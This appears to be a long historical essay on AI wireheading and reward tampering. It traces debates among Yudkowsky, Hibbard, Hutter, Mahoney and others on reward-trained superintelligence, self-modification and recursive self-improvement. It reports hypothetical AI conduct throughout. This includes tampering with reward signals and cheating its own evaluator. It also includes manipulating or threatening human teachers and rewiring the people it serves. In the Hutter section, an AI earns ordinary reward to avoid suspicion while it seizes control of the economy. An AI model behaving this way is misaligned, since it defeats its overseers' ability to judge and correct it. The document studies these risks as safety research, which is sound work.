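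The machine also needs a good model of itself. It can reject a harmful change only if it predicts the harm, and it could easily misjudge a change that made it much faster but slightly damaged its goals. Brian Tomasik (2014) suggests that many agents will avoid wireheading either because they are too dumb to know how to do it or because they are smart enough to see that it would defeat their current goals. A machine that improves itself from a low starting point would have to pass through a stage between these two, where it can find a way to wirehead but cannot yet see that doing so would defeat its goals. Tomasik calls his argument speculative, and Tyler says there is no rigorous proof that real systems will keep stable goals once they can modify themselves.

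### A system trained only on reward

The third reply does not rule out wireheading in a machine whose present goal is reward. If the machine plans ahead and ranks futures by the reward signal it expects to receive, a future with a jammed signal is the best one available, and "Oh boy!" is the correct reaction. This is Bostrom's pleasure-driven machine. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) cites a formal result of this kind for reward-maximizing agents and notes that agents without a reward signal have no exact counterpart to the rat's lever.

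A system that does not plan is vulnerable for a different reason. It repeats whatever came before a high reward, so if it stumbles on a way to tamper with the reward signal, it will do so again. It doesn't compare possible futures, so it can't foresee the problem and avoid it. *Creating Friendly AI* discusses a similar case a few pages after its second wireheading section. Yudkowsky imagines copying an AI, mutating the copies at random and keeping the ones that play chess best. This would tend to erode everything that doesn't help win at chess, and neither the mutations nor the chess scores would reveal the loss. He thought that this method might produce a superintelligence given enough computing power, but probably not a friendly one.

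A system trained on reward will not necessarily want reward. A machine rewarded for clean floors might come to value clean floors, in which case it would pass Yudkowsky's test. But as long as cleaning is the only way to earn reward, its trainers cannot tell from the reward signal whether it values clean floors or the reward itself. It would behave the same way in either case until it could tamper with the signal.

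Tyler thought reward-based designs looked especially vulnerable, and noted that a network driven by positive and negative feedback was also the only kind proven to work in practice. He presumably meant the brain. Yampolskiy was more pessimistic in his 2014 survey. He found that many people thought rational self-improving machines would choose not to wirehead, but concluded that the problem remained unsolved for machines above a certain level of ability.

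### The oldest problem in Friendly AI

The book's second wireheading section opens with Lenat's account of H59 and of the rule that deleted itself. Yudkowsky describes self-modifying systems ruining their own goals, or spreading content that exploits their goal systems, as "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". He thought Eurisko arguably marked the beginning of seed AI, and Lenat's protected layer, the first solution to this problem, arguably marked the beginning of Friendly AI.

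Yudkowsky agreed that sealing off the goal system had worked for Eurisko and would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but he did not think it could last. Creating Friendly AI rules out any safeguard that relies on the AI having limited intelligence, and he considered it cautious to assume that nobody can constrain an advanced AI by force. Sealing the goal system also prevents the AI from improving it. Yampolskiy, who cites the book on this, adds that a superintelligence might break the lock, get a third party to break it, or influence the designers who put it there.

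In Yudkowsky's diagnosis, Eurisko's trouble was lack of foresight. The program searched with a little intelligence, more than evolution has, but too little to predict what a change would do before making it. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat on another case that fits. Some mornings Lenat found the program "dead", because overnight it had changed its rules of judgement to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries. It could then score well by doing nothing until morning. A moderately mature AI, Yudkowsky argued, would recognize results like these as bad, so the task is to get it to look before it acts. His proposal works roughly as follows:

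1. The programmers tell the young AI that changes to its goal system are very likely to have bad results. The AI stores this as a piece of knowledge, and no code is locked.
2. Whenever the AI considers changing itself, it checks whether the description of what it would change refers explicitly to the goal system. If it does, the AI treats the change as possibly dangerous.
3. If the AI cannot predict the consequences of a dangerous change, it does not make it. At this stage the rule has the same effect as Lenat's lock.
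4. As the AI comes to understand what its goal system is for, it can predict the results of particular changes in detail, and can allow the ones it expects to be safe.

The ban therefore loosens "at precisely that time when flexibility becomes necessary". Yudkowsky had favored explaining goals over locking them in since 1999, when he wrote that programmers protect imposed goals by adding more and more coercions and code that can't be changed, but protect reasoned goals by explaining them in more detail.

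Yudkowsky argues that an AI's goals can give it a non-circular reason to protect them, because what a goal is about is separate from the code that represents it. It would be circular for a man to say he must go on caring about hamburgers because otherwise he would have fewer hamburgers. But someone who values their intelligence can refuse a lobotomy without circular reasoning, even though their frontal lobes take part in the decision. Similarly, an AI that wants people to be safe has an ordinary practical reason to keep the code that represents this goal working.

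Yudkowsky also applies the distinction to subgoals that might promote themselves. Suppose an AI estimates that a subgoal has a 90 percent chance of serving its parent goal. Changing the stored figure to 100 percent would give the subgoal more time and resources, but it would take them from other subgoals and leave the real chance at 90 percent. An AI that looks far enough ahead to see this has no reason to make the change. Yudkowsky insists that subgoals have no power to promote or protect themselves, because a higher-level process makes every decision and judges it only by the supergoals. This is a sensible design, but not every machine has it. Eurisko's rules could write to its records directly, and one of them, H59, promoted itself without a check by any higher-level process.

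The ban's second step also has a gap. H59 wrote its name in the records of discoveries without changing the scoring formula, and a machine that freezes a thermometer changes no code. Neither action has to refer to the goal system, so neither would trigger the check. The fourth step relies on the AI to judge when its foresight is good enough, so an AI that overrates its foresight will relax the ban too early. The first step works only if the machine treats its programmers' warnings as evidence about what it should want. A machine that wants only reward could use those warnings to learn where the reward comes from.

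In June 2006, Yudkowsky was arguing with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard about reward-trained superintelligence. Hibbard had written that he was sure Yudkowsky had not repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky replied in an email that he could not think offhand of "any particular positive proposal" in it that he would call correct, except perhaps a passage that rederived a standard result about the value of information. He wrote that some of the book's criticisms of other methods still held, since it is "far easier to say what is wrong than what is right". The learned ban was a positive proposal, so that judgment covers it, but the criticism of sealed goal systems may be among those he still accepted. He did not mention the argument that an AI will judge a wireheaded future by its present goals.

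## Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky on reward-trained superintelligence

Yudkowsky wrote the June 2006 email disowning the proposals of *Creating Friendly AI* during an argument about a plan by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard expected people to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat behavior that brings it reward, and he wanted human happiness to be the reward. The two argued about this from 2002 to 2006, mostly on SL4. In 2012 Hibbard conceded that the plan had a serious error, though not the one Yudkowsky's best-known example describes.

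### Happiness read from faces

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid robots to harm people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected such laws because they are always ambiguous, and he disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this learned ability into a far more capable machine, which would get positive reward when people were happy and negative reward when they were not. That machine would also learn to predict future happiness, and its predictions would serve as values too.

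Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that if a machine maximized average happiness, its reward might rise when unhappy people died. He therefore modeled the machine on a mother, who puts her energy where her children need it. He also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any values that served its own interests.

The plan could still fail in two ways, which the later debate often confused. The machine might learn the wrong target because its recognizer counts something as happiness that its builders would not. Or it might wirehead, meaning that it seizes the reward channel by rewriting the recognizer or altering the people whose faces it reads. Better training examples would help prevent the first failure, but even a perfect recognizer would not protect against a machine that can rewrite it.

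### A machine that deletes its own reward system

The exchange began in October 2002, when Hibbard answered criticisms on SL4 of four claims from his new book, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had posted there. In December, Yudkowsky predicted that a simple reward-driven system would "almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself. That sounds like wireheading, but he meant something close to the opposite:

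1. Past rewards have given the machine certain goals, and it judges possible futures by those goals.
2. If the reward system keeps running, it may change the goals.
3. A machine with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones.
4. Judged by its present goals, the machine should therefore delete the reward system.

Yudkowsky wrote that such a machine "flash-freezes itself". It would keep whatever half-taught goals it had when it learned to edit itself, but it could still become more capable, since more ability would help with almost any goal. Under this argument, self-improvement with the wrong goals is therefore a more likely outcome than wireheading.

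Hibbard replied that a brain cannot do without reinforcement learning as long as it cannot perfectly predict the universe. His machine would foresee how each change to itself would affect its values, and refuse the harmful ones. He suggested asking any sane mother whether she would modify her brain so that she no longer loved her children. (Goertzel, he noted, had raised the opposite worry, that the machine's values would drift.)

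Both men assumed that an agent protects what it values, which for Yudkowsky meant the goals it had learned so far and for Hibbard meant human happiness. Here, as in *Creating Friendly AI*, this assumption does not guard against a machine that values the reward signal itself.

### Mannequins and a second layer

In May 2003 the argument turned to politics. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, warned that corporations would build AIs that value profit and governments would build AIs that value power, unless the public forced them to do otherwise. Yudkowsky answered that this assumed a world with "no rapid recursive self-improvement", whereas he was worried about AIs that were capable of it. Hibbard denied making that assumption.

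Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would make a safe outcome more likely. Hibbard replied with a definition of happiness based on facial expressions, voices and body language, and said experts in human behavior would do the training. Yudkowsky objected, in words Hibbard quoted back the next day, that "euphoride", evidently a drug, would satisfy this definition, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Yudkowsky added that the design would appear to work until the AI could replace people, or as long as it calculated that it would lose the fight.

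The mannequins illustrate a wrong target, because the recognizer misclassifies them as happy people. The drug, by contrast, acts on real people, and the recognizer correctly identifies their smiles.

Hibbard gave the same answer to both. He wrote that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet his model never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But such a model only predicts what will produce the sound, and a tape recorder would. Hibbard rejects the recorder because he cares about his wife as well as the sound. A machine rewarded only for the sound would not come to care about her just by predicting better.

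In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard replaced the fixed recognizer in his design from the previous year with one that keeps learning. One set of processes would learn to recognize humans and their happiness, and would earn reward when the people it currently recognized agreed with it. Another set would learn how to act in the world, and would earn reward when people were happy by the recognizer's current standard. Hibbard also gave heavy weight to long-term happiness, and more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. The dead might continue to count at the unhappiest value, so that killing unhappy people would never increase the reward.

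The new layer lets people correct a wrong target, but it also gives the machine another part of the reward channel to tamper with. If people's agreement trains the recognizer, the machine can change its reward by influencing those people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this kind of influence over how a reward function is trained "feedback tampering". Letting the currently recognized humans decide who counts as human next is also circular, since anything wrongly recognized as human early on would help make later decisions.

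### Smiley faces and tanks

In 2006 Yudkowsky was drafting a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing, and he used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure. He told a story about a neural network that the US Army had trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Would a network trained on smiling people, he asked, put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class? If so, a superintelligence with that network hard-wired into it might leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". (His emails to Hibbard offer no record of the tank experiment, but the argument needs only that such a thing could happen.)

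Hibbard thought this absurd. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he pointed out that Yudkowsky's machine is clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason", which Yudkowsky later quoted in *Magical Categories*. In an email of 7 June, Hibbard demanded to know which failure Yudkowsky was predicting. He argued that reinforcement learning was nothing to fear if it could not produce intelligence, and that if it could, the machine would know what a face was.

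Yudkowsky had already answered part of this the day before, when he wrote, "The AI *is* the code." The machine does not review its own program and reject it for doing the wrong thing. A young AI cannot fill the galaxy with smileys, so nobody corrects it for wanting to. Once it can, the smileys will far outweigh people's frowns.

His fuller answer, on 12 June, distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them as people want. Any computer can tell a smiley from a smile, because the pictures have different pixels. Whether both belong under "happy" is not written in the pixels. Yudkowsky gave an example with two sets of data, here reduced to counts:

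| | Training set | New set | Marking people want | Another possible marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 3 | 2 | plus | plus |
| Molecular smileys | 0 | 3 | minus | plus |
| Dogs, cats, boats and cars | 12 | 8 | minus | minus |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | 0 | 5 | minus | minus |

Suppose one machine has learned the rule "a person smiling" and another has learned "an upturned curve below two dots". Both mark all 15 training pictures correctly, and on the 18 new items they differ only over the three smileys. In principle the training set is compatible with all 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible markings of the new items. Which marking a machine produces depends on how its learning algorithm generalizes, which its programmers may not understand. If each plus earns reward, the second machine will make smileys, because a given amount of matter yields far more smileys than people.

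Yudkowsky's smiley argument is about wrong targets and doesn't support the idea that machines will wirehead. The machine leaves its recognizer alone and pursues what it was trained to pursue. Greater intelligence would make it better at producing smileys but give it no reason to stop. Hibbard's charge of contradiction therefore fails, because a machine can be skilled at remaking galaxies and still have a bad rule for "happy".

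Hibbard's best reply, on 15 June, was that people constantly rely on one another to classify things in the same way, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify things as they do if agreeing with them earns it reward. People agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human. This is a fair defence of the 2004 design, in which the machine could show people a smiley and learn from their answer. It is a much weaker defence of the 2001 design, whose recognizer was finished before the machine became intelligent.

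Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two designs. He suggested that the 2004 machine might count "tiny molecular speakers" that chirp "Yes! Good job!" as human agreement. Using human agreement doesn't remove the problem, because the machine must also learn from examples what counts as agreement. But he showed only that such a mistake is possible. Knowing how many rules fit the data does little to predict which one a good learner will choose, and people do learn each other's categories from a few examples.

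### The objection that Hibbard came to accept

A less famous exchange on SL4 came closer to the flaw that Hibbard later admitted. On 8 June 2006 he was defending his scenario against another member, Robin Lee Powell, who thought it failed immediately because a machine could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that this would not count as "long-term life satisfaction". He said we recognize such satisfaction in people who are active, have love in their lives and do meaningful work, and the machine would recognize it too. Powell said that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI took account only of what makes them happy.

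*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* later made an argument similar to Hibbard's. It questioned why a machine should be called superintelligent if it planned to rewire everyone's brains so that they were happy sitting in bottles of dopamine, since most people would call that plan insane. This objection depends on what "intelligent" means, because a machine could be extremely good at getting what it was built to get and still know that people would think its plan insane.

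Hibbard conceded the point six years later. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that the AI would modify humans to make it easier to give them "long-term life satisfaction", the same phrase he had used against Powell. His 2001 and 2004 proposals had this flaw, as did a 2008 version.

This is a borderline case of a problem with the reward channel. In Hibbard's plan, the people the machine is supposed to help are also the measure of how well it helps them. An altered person might be truly satisfied, in which case the recognizer would make no error. But the machine would have raised its own score by changing its judges, in effect doing to people what Olds did to rats when he put electrodes in them.

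### Hutter's warning and Dewey's

Hibbard called his error a special case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and cited two earlier descriptions of it. One was on page 239 of Marcus Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). Hutter had defined AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that no computer could fully run. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets it up, the agent acts in numbered cycles, receives a reward *r* in each, and tries to maximize the total up to some final cycle *m*:

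*r*ₖ + *r*ₖ₊₁ + … + *r*ₘ

Hutter expected people to supply the rewards, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But a reward of 1 adds the same amount to the agent's total reward whether the teacher gave it out of satisfaction or fear. Hibbard (2014) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that Hutter warned the agent might manipulate or threaten people to get more reward.

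In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter returned to the subject and guessed how AIXI would behave in human society. He answered "likely yes" to whether it would improve itself, "since this helps to increase reward", and "likely no" to whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system, because it would die and lose its future reward. This is a rare direct comparison of the two outcomes, and Hutter thought self-improvement was more likely. However, his "no" applies only to drugs. He also guessed that AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teacher, which is another form of wireheading. Hutter referred readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who argued that such agents would choose to delude themselves.

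The machine could also avoid its expected death by first securing electricity and spare parts, so the wish to wirehead can itself be a reason to become more powerful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a machine that takes control of much of the economy for this purpose before permanently setting its reward to the maximum. Until the takeover, it might earn ordinary reward just to avoid suspicion, much as Yudkowsky's mannequin-maker waits until it can win. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, likewise argue that reinforcement learning gives a capable agent an incentive to seek power over the source of its reward. They propose an agent that eventually learns that interfering with the outside world has no effect on its reward.

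*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, suggests a different outcome. In a note, it allows that an agent of this kind may wirehead, and may also never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

The other work Hibbard cited was Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). By Hibbard's account, Dewey argued that reinforcement learners will change their surroundings to maximize reward without doing what their designers intended. Dewey proposed instead a "value learner", an agent that starts out unsure which utility function it should maximize and treats what it observes as evidence. A reply to Dewey on the forum LessWrong, *value learners and wireheading*, argues that such an agent cannot wirehead in the traditional sense, because its utility function changes by a rule for weighing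 evidence and it has no physical dial to turn. This protection depends on how good the rule is, since an agent may still be able to arrange the evidence it sees.

### Letting today's people judge

Hibbard published his replacement in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), the same month as his admission. The paper starts from the problem that an AI needs great learning ability to find out what people value, but isn't safe until it knows. Hibbard's solution was to split the work between two agents.

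The first agent only learns. Many safe, human-level AIs talk to people on its behalf while it watches, and it then reports a model of the world that includes each person's values. It chooses the program *q* that maximizes

P(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−length of *q*)

where *h* is everything it has observed and the length is in bits. A program that is one bit longer wins only if it makes the observations more than four times as probable. Hibbard proved that this agent takes no unintended actions. The observations are complete before it reports, so its report cannot alter them, and it makes no predictions about what people will do with the report.

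The second agent acts. To score a possible future, it uses its model of each person to simulate them exploring that future and rating it from 0 to 1. It then averages the ratings, after an adjustment that gives more credit for raising low ones. Hibbard saw that using the ratings of people as they will be in that future would repeat his old mistake. Suppose that curing a disease would earn a rating of 0.8 from a patient now and 0.8 afterwards, while rewiring the patient to enjoy anything would earn 0.1 now and 1.0 afterwards. An agent that uses the future patient's ratings will do the rewiring, while one that uses the present patient's ratings will find the cure. Hibbard therefore specified that the ratings must come from an explicit list of people, with the values they hold when the second agent starts work. The list also removes any reason to create new people who are easy to please.

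This applies Yudkowsky's argument from *Creating Friendly AI*, that an agent should judge a future by its present goals, to the values of the people the agent serves. It deals well with the agent's incentive to alter those values. But people's values change and new people are born, so Hibbard thought the agent should relearn the values periodically, which he acknowledged was risky. An agent acting on its current values may have reason to prevent or steer the next update. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) analyzes this conflict and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Much the same conflict led Yudkowsky to predict in 2002 that a reward-trained machine would delete its reward system.

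Hibbard offered no proof that the second agent avoids all unintended behavior, but argued that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible rating. This argument holds only if the agent has modeled people accurately. Hibbard (2019) compared his design with Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and acknowledged that nobody could compute the design in practice. The Singularity Institute gave the 2012 paper a prize for the best safety paper at its conference.

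Hibbard never accepted the smiley-face argument. In his 2012 note, he still calls it an error and adds that his own admission has made it "moot". The 2012 design answers part of the argument, since a mannequin cannot get onto a list of people that the designers compiled. But the agent still has to learn what those people value from a limited set of observations, which is the kind of inference Yudkowsky's example was about. Hibbard also held to his 2003 political argument. He wrote at the end of the 2012 paper that the greater danger was that people would use such machines as weapons in military and economic competition with one another.

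## The SL4 debate on whether a program can improve itself without an outside judge

Every plan that Hibbard proposed relied on people to say what counted as success. Matt Mahoney, another SL4 member, wanted to know whether a program could improve itself without such a judge. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, posted on 15 June 2008, he asked the list for a model of recursive self-improvement, by which he meant a simulated world whose agents make themselves more intelligent (Mahoney, 2008). He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which programs change at random and a test that someone else chose decides which survive. He also ruled out agents that get outside information on how to improve. Eurisko would have failed on both counts, because Lenat judged its output each morning and kept redesigning the format of its rules.

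Mahoney reasoned that if people were about to build self-improving machines, someone should be able to demonstrate self-improvement in agents much less intelligent than people. One of his arguments that it was possible was that about ten million bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn a billion bits of knowledge, so people may be able to understand their own design. His arguments against it included that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200, and that a program cannot output another program of greater algorithmic complexity. His most general objection was that an agent able to make or test a more intelligent agent reliably "would already be that smart".

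### Complexity is not the obstacle

The argument from complexity was the easiest to answer. The algorithmic complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record.

Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample on 22 June, and McCabe (2008) quoted it in *Is there a model for RSI?* two days later. A machine copies itself, and each copy has a model number one higher than its parent's. The line of copies never ends, but only finitely many machines are as simple as the first or simpler, so at some point a machine no more complex than the first must produce one that is more complex than the first. The gain is tiny, since specifying the millionth copy takes only about 20 extra bits.

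Thomas McCabe accepted the counterexample but thought complexity was irrelevant. He wrote that a billion PCs are vastly more useful than one, though probably not vastly more complex. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* takes this further by imagining a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which life evolves and builds a civilization across many galaxies. The civilization's complexity is still about 400 bits, much less than that of one human brain. Conversely, swallowing "a bucket of random bits" would make a mind more complex without making it better at mathematics. A program can also replace a routine with a faster one that provably gives the same answers, and so get more done in the same time with hardly any change in complexity.

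### Tests that are hard to pass and easy to mark

Mahoney's objection about testing is more serious. Stuart Armstrong tried to meet the challenge with a model he called "crude" and "simplistic". Judging by Mahoney's reply on 20 June, its agents began with an artificial handicap and then removed it. Armstrong thought he had shown that simple agents could improve themselves without evolution, and that people had approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level. He admitted that the "big hole" was whether anything as intelligent as a person could do the same as his simple agents.

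Mahoney answered that a parent must have "sole authority" to judge its children's fitness. Handicapped agents would count only if they could tell for themselves that their offspring had lost the handicap, and even then they could never surpass the agents their designer had started from. List members had also suggested tests of above-human intelligence, such as winning an election or making a hit film. Those tests rely on voters or filmgoers, who are collectively more intelligent than any one person, but no such crowd could judge a machine more intelligent than all of humanity.

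Mahoney then looked for tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes instantly, but nobody knew a practical way to recover them from the product. A parent could therefore check a child's answer without being able to find it. This partly answers his objection that the tester must already be as smart as whatever it tests. In his simple chess version, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself, the two play, the loser dies, and the winner makes the next copy. After many rounds the survivors should be very good at chess.

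A program that plays a game perfectly has nothing left to improve, so Mahoney considered factoring larger and larger numbers instead. He thought there was a deeper problem, however. The only reason people believe factoring is hard is that many have tried and failed, so an agent that succeeds has shown only that it is slightly more intelligent than the people who failed. He wrote that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

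That goes too far, because picking two large primes and multiplying them takes very little intelligence. If each new program can factor longer numbers than its parent in the same time on the same hardware, the programs are getting better at factoring, even if no one has proved that factoring is hard. But factoring is a single skill, and a program that gets better at it won't necessarily get better at rewriting programs.

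In Mahoney's last version, the agents make up their own puzzles and play to the death. He suspected that this would fail because a random change usually makes the child less intelligent, and the test is too inaccurate to compensate. To illustrate how much the test's accuracy matters, suppose that one altered copy in 100 is better than its parent. If the better player wins 60 percent of contests, about 40 of every 100 copies will replace their parents, but only about 1.5 percent of those replacements will be improvements. If the better player wins 99.9 percent of contests, about 91 percent of the replacements will be improvements.

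### Mahoney's "rather trivial" program

On 14 September Mahoney told the SL4 list that he had written a "rather trivial" self-improving program and a draft paper that tried to define self-improvement rigorously. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) reproduces the exchange that followed. Under Mahoney's definition, a program has a goal if giving it more time to run would raise the score of its output. Yampolskiy's survey *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) says that Mahoney defined self-improvement relative to such a goal and a time limit. It also says that recursively self-improving software had not yet been proven possible.

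Mahoney's program proves at most that something can meet his definition, and such a definition is easy to meet. If the goal is a high model number, de Blanc's copying machine counts as improving forever, even though its thousandth copy is no better than the first at anything else.

Denis, who posted under that name alone, objected the next day that self-rewriting is "only an illusion". His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces in the right order. A program that solves it keeps a list of pending moves in memory. Someone watching the list might mistake it for a program that keeps changing its own instructions, but the real program never changes. Denis argued that a self-rewriting program likewise just edits data, and that all it gains is the memory its old code took up.

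Mahoney conceded that his definitions did not distinguish a self-rewriting program from an ordinary program with a goal. The objection defeats the definition but does not rule out self-improvement, because a program that only edits data can still get much better at a task, as most learning programs do.

Mahoney then proposed a narrower definition. The agents must use only information that was available at the start. They must also understand their own goal, be able to calculate it, and be able to check whether they or their offspring are getting closer to it. He thought books on how to write books might qualify, as might computers that help design faster computers. He excluded evolution, machine learning and human education because the system that makes the improvements has different goals from the agents it improves, as a teacher has different goals from a student. He ended by asking how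 to state the definition formally, but nobody in the exchange did so.

In October Denis suggested treating self-improvement as the ordinary problem of finding more efficient ways to solve problems. No computer can do this in full generality, so he wanted to give the program a "context", meaning knowledge about the kinds of problem that really occur. But unless the designers supply all of that knowledge at the start, the program must get some of it from outside, which Mahoney's narrower definition excludes.

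Writers still disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to better models, while others reserve it for strong feedback, according to METR (2026), an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI. Neither usage includes Mahoney's ban on outside judges. In August 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Locus, an AI research system from the startup Intology, had scored 44.7 percent on PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI system can improve a model whose weights anyone can download. Locus also beat the human baseline when it had a very large amount of computing power. This is AI improving AI, but Mahoney would not have accepted it as an answer because people wrote the benchmark used to judge the improvement.

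### Cheating at one's own test

An agent that alone judges its children's fitness contains its own evaluator, so it can change the evaluator when it changes itself. In his essay on wireheading, Tyler describes a machine that is supposed to find as many prime numbers as possible and keeps count of them. It could raise the count without testing any numbers. An outside judge could catch this by asking for the primes and checking them, but if the machine is its own only judge, nobody else checks the count.

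Mahoney noticed something similar in his chess model. A randomly altered child might not accept the rules, and "may kill its opponent after losing its queen". Survival is the score in this model, so that child would be wireheading, because it interferes with the measurement instead of playing better chess. Mahoney set the problem aside by supposing that "we eliminate cheating in our model". But eliminating cheating takes a referee that the agents cannot alter, which is an outside judge.

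His challenge therefore contains a conflict. An outside judge limits agents to improvements it can recognize, but without one, a child that corrupts the test will beat one that passes it honestly whenever corruption is easier. The conflict is smaller for tasks whose answers are easy to check, because a small checker that the agents can't alter can verify answers it could never have found. That works for factoring and formal proofs, but nobody on the list had such a checker for general intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) still lists the difficulty of evaluation among critics' main reasons for doubting rapid self-improvement.

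### Whether anyone expected wireheading to come first

John Clark, writing on the Extropians list in October 1998, came closest to saying that a self-modifying AI is more likely to wirehead than to explode in intelligence, though nobody in these debates said so explicitly. *Mind machines, a badly neglected topic?* (Legg, 1998) quotes him at length. Den Otter had imagined a machine worn on the head that gives instant, safe pleasure, and Clark thought such technology might explain why people have found no sign of extraterrestrials. A mind that could edit its own emotions and goals could swap a difficult ambition for an easy one, or flood itself with "a feeling of pride and self satisfaction" and accomplish nothing. It might then not want to change back. Clark's reason was that "complex mechanisms don't do well in positive feedback loops", and he extended this to "Jupiter brains", hypothetical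 computers the size of a planet.

Clark offered this only as a possibility. It implies that some minds become enormously powerful before they ruin themselves, since a Jupiter brain could hardly exist otherwise. He says that anyone who finds the prospect terrible can change their mind about it, but someone who finds it terrible has no reason to do so. A better argument would be that a mind could drift there in small steps, each of which looked harmless at the time.

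Hanson replied on 2 November in terms of the "great filter", whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to become a civilization visible across space. In *Mind machines, a badly neglected topic?*, Hanson (1998) put the total odds against this at more than 10²⁰ to one and doubted that pleasure machines could account for even a factor of ten. To do so, they would have to destroy the civilization completely on nine planets out of ten, and no other advanced civilization could appear there for at least a billion years. He could imagine large fractions of a population succumbing, but not such complete and lasting destruction. This is a good reply about populations, because the few who abstain can carry on, but it is much less reassuring about a single AI, since there would be no others to carry on if it succumbed.

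Doug Bailey, another list member, proposed storing a backup of the latest acceptable version of his mind as a safeguard, with a separate gatekeeper AI in charge of it. After a day, the gatekeeper would wake the backup, which would judge the new version and could reinstate itself. Cautious people could hold these reviews as often as every second. The proposal in effect gave self-modification an outside judge, the person's earlier self. But the judge would be less capable than the mind it assessed. And if each approved version became the next judge, a long series of small, acceptable changes could still lead to a mind the first judge would have rejected.

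Bostrom's 1997 prediction about pleasure-driven machines was firmer. It requires a machine to have full control of itself, which he thought superintelligences would tend to acquire. But his argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it doesn't address whether wireheading would stop a machine from reaching that level.

In October 2009, Clark was arguing on SL4 about infinite loops in minds with fixed goals. By Robin Lee Powell's account, Clark worried that such a mind would get stuck forever on a task it could not finish, whereas a mind that can get bored would give up. Turing had proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out whether any given program will ever stop. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, replied that this proof assumes infinite memory. A computer with finite memory has a finite number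 of possible states, so a program that reaches the same state twice must be looping, and in principle a monitor can detect this.

Powell thought a machine mind could even check its own code this way, piece by piece, but he miscounted the possible states. He thought the number grew with the square of the number of bits in memory, but every extra bit doubles it. A single megabyte has about 2 to the power of 8 million possible states, far more than any disk could list. Powell also made a simpler point that does not depend on the count, which is that a mind can notice it is making no progress and try something else without giving up its goal. That would not help a wirehead, because a machine that keeps raising its own score will appear, by that score, to be making excellent progress.

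Curt Welch made the most confident prediction of wireheading, in a Usenet discussion that Tyler began in May 2009. Goertzel had written that a reward-seeking system plans for a future that it "will consider to be good" once it gets there, and that this makes such systems prone to wireheading. In *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*, Tyler (2009) objected that a system trained on reward might come to believe that its goal lies in the outside world. He gave the example of people, many of whom refuse highly rewarding drugs.

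Welch replied that such a system is safe only while it is ignorant, because its apparent goals are just habits that led to reward in the past. Designers could fit pain sensors to keep it from opening its own processor box, but a clever machine could build a second machine to open the box, and strap itself down beforehand. He concluded that AIs that understand what they are and have the means "simply _will_ wirehead themselves", because that is what people built them to do, though he allowed that hardware protection might prevent it. He thought people's restraint proves little, because most do not know what they are and none has ever had a way to wirehead properly.

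Tyler answered that designers could build a machine that is certain its purpose is to collect gold. If it assigns that belief a probability of exactly 1, no evidence can lower it, and the machine will treat a reward counter in its own brain as a distraction. Tyler and Welch were describing different machines. Welch's machine chooses actions by expected reward, whatever it believes about its purpose, while Tyler's acts on that belief. Tyler's machine would be impossible to correct if its designers had made a mistake about gold.

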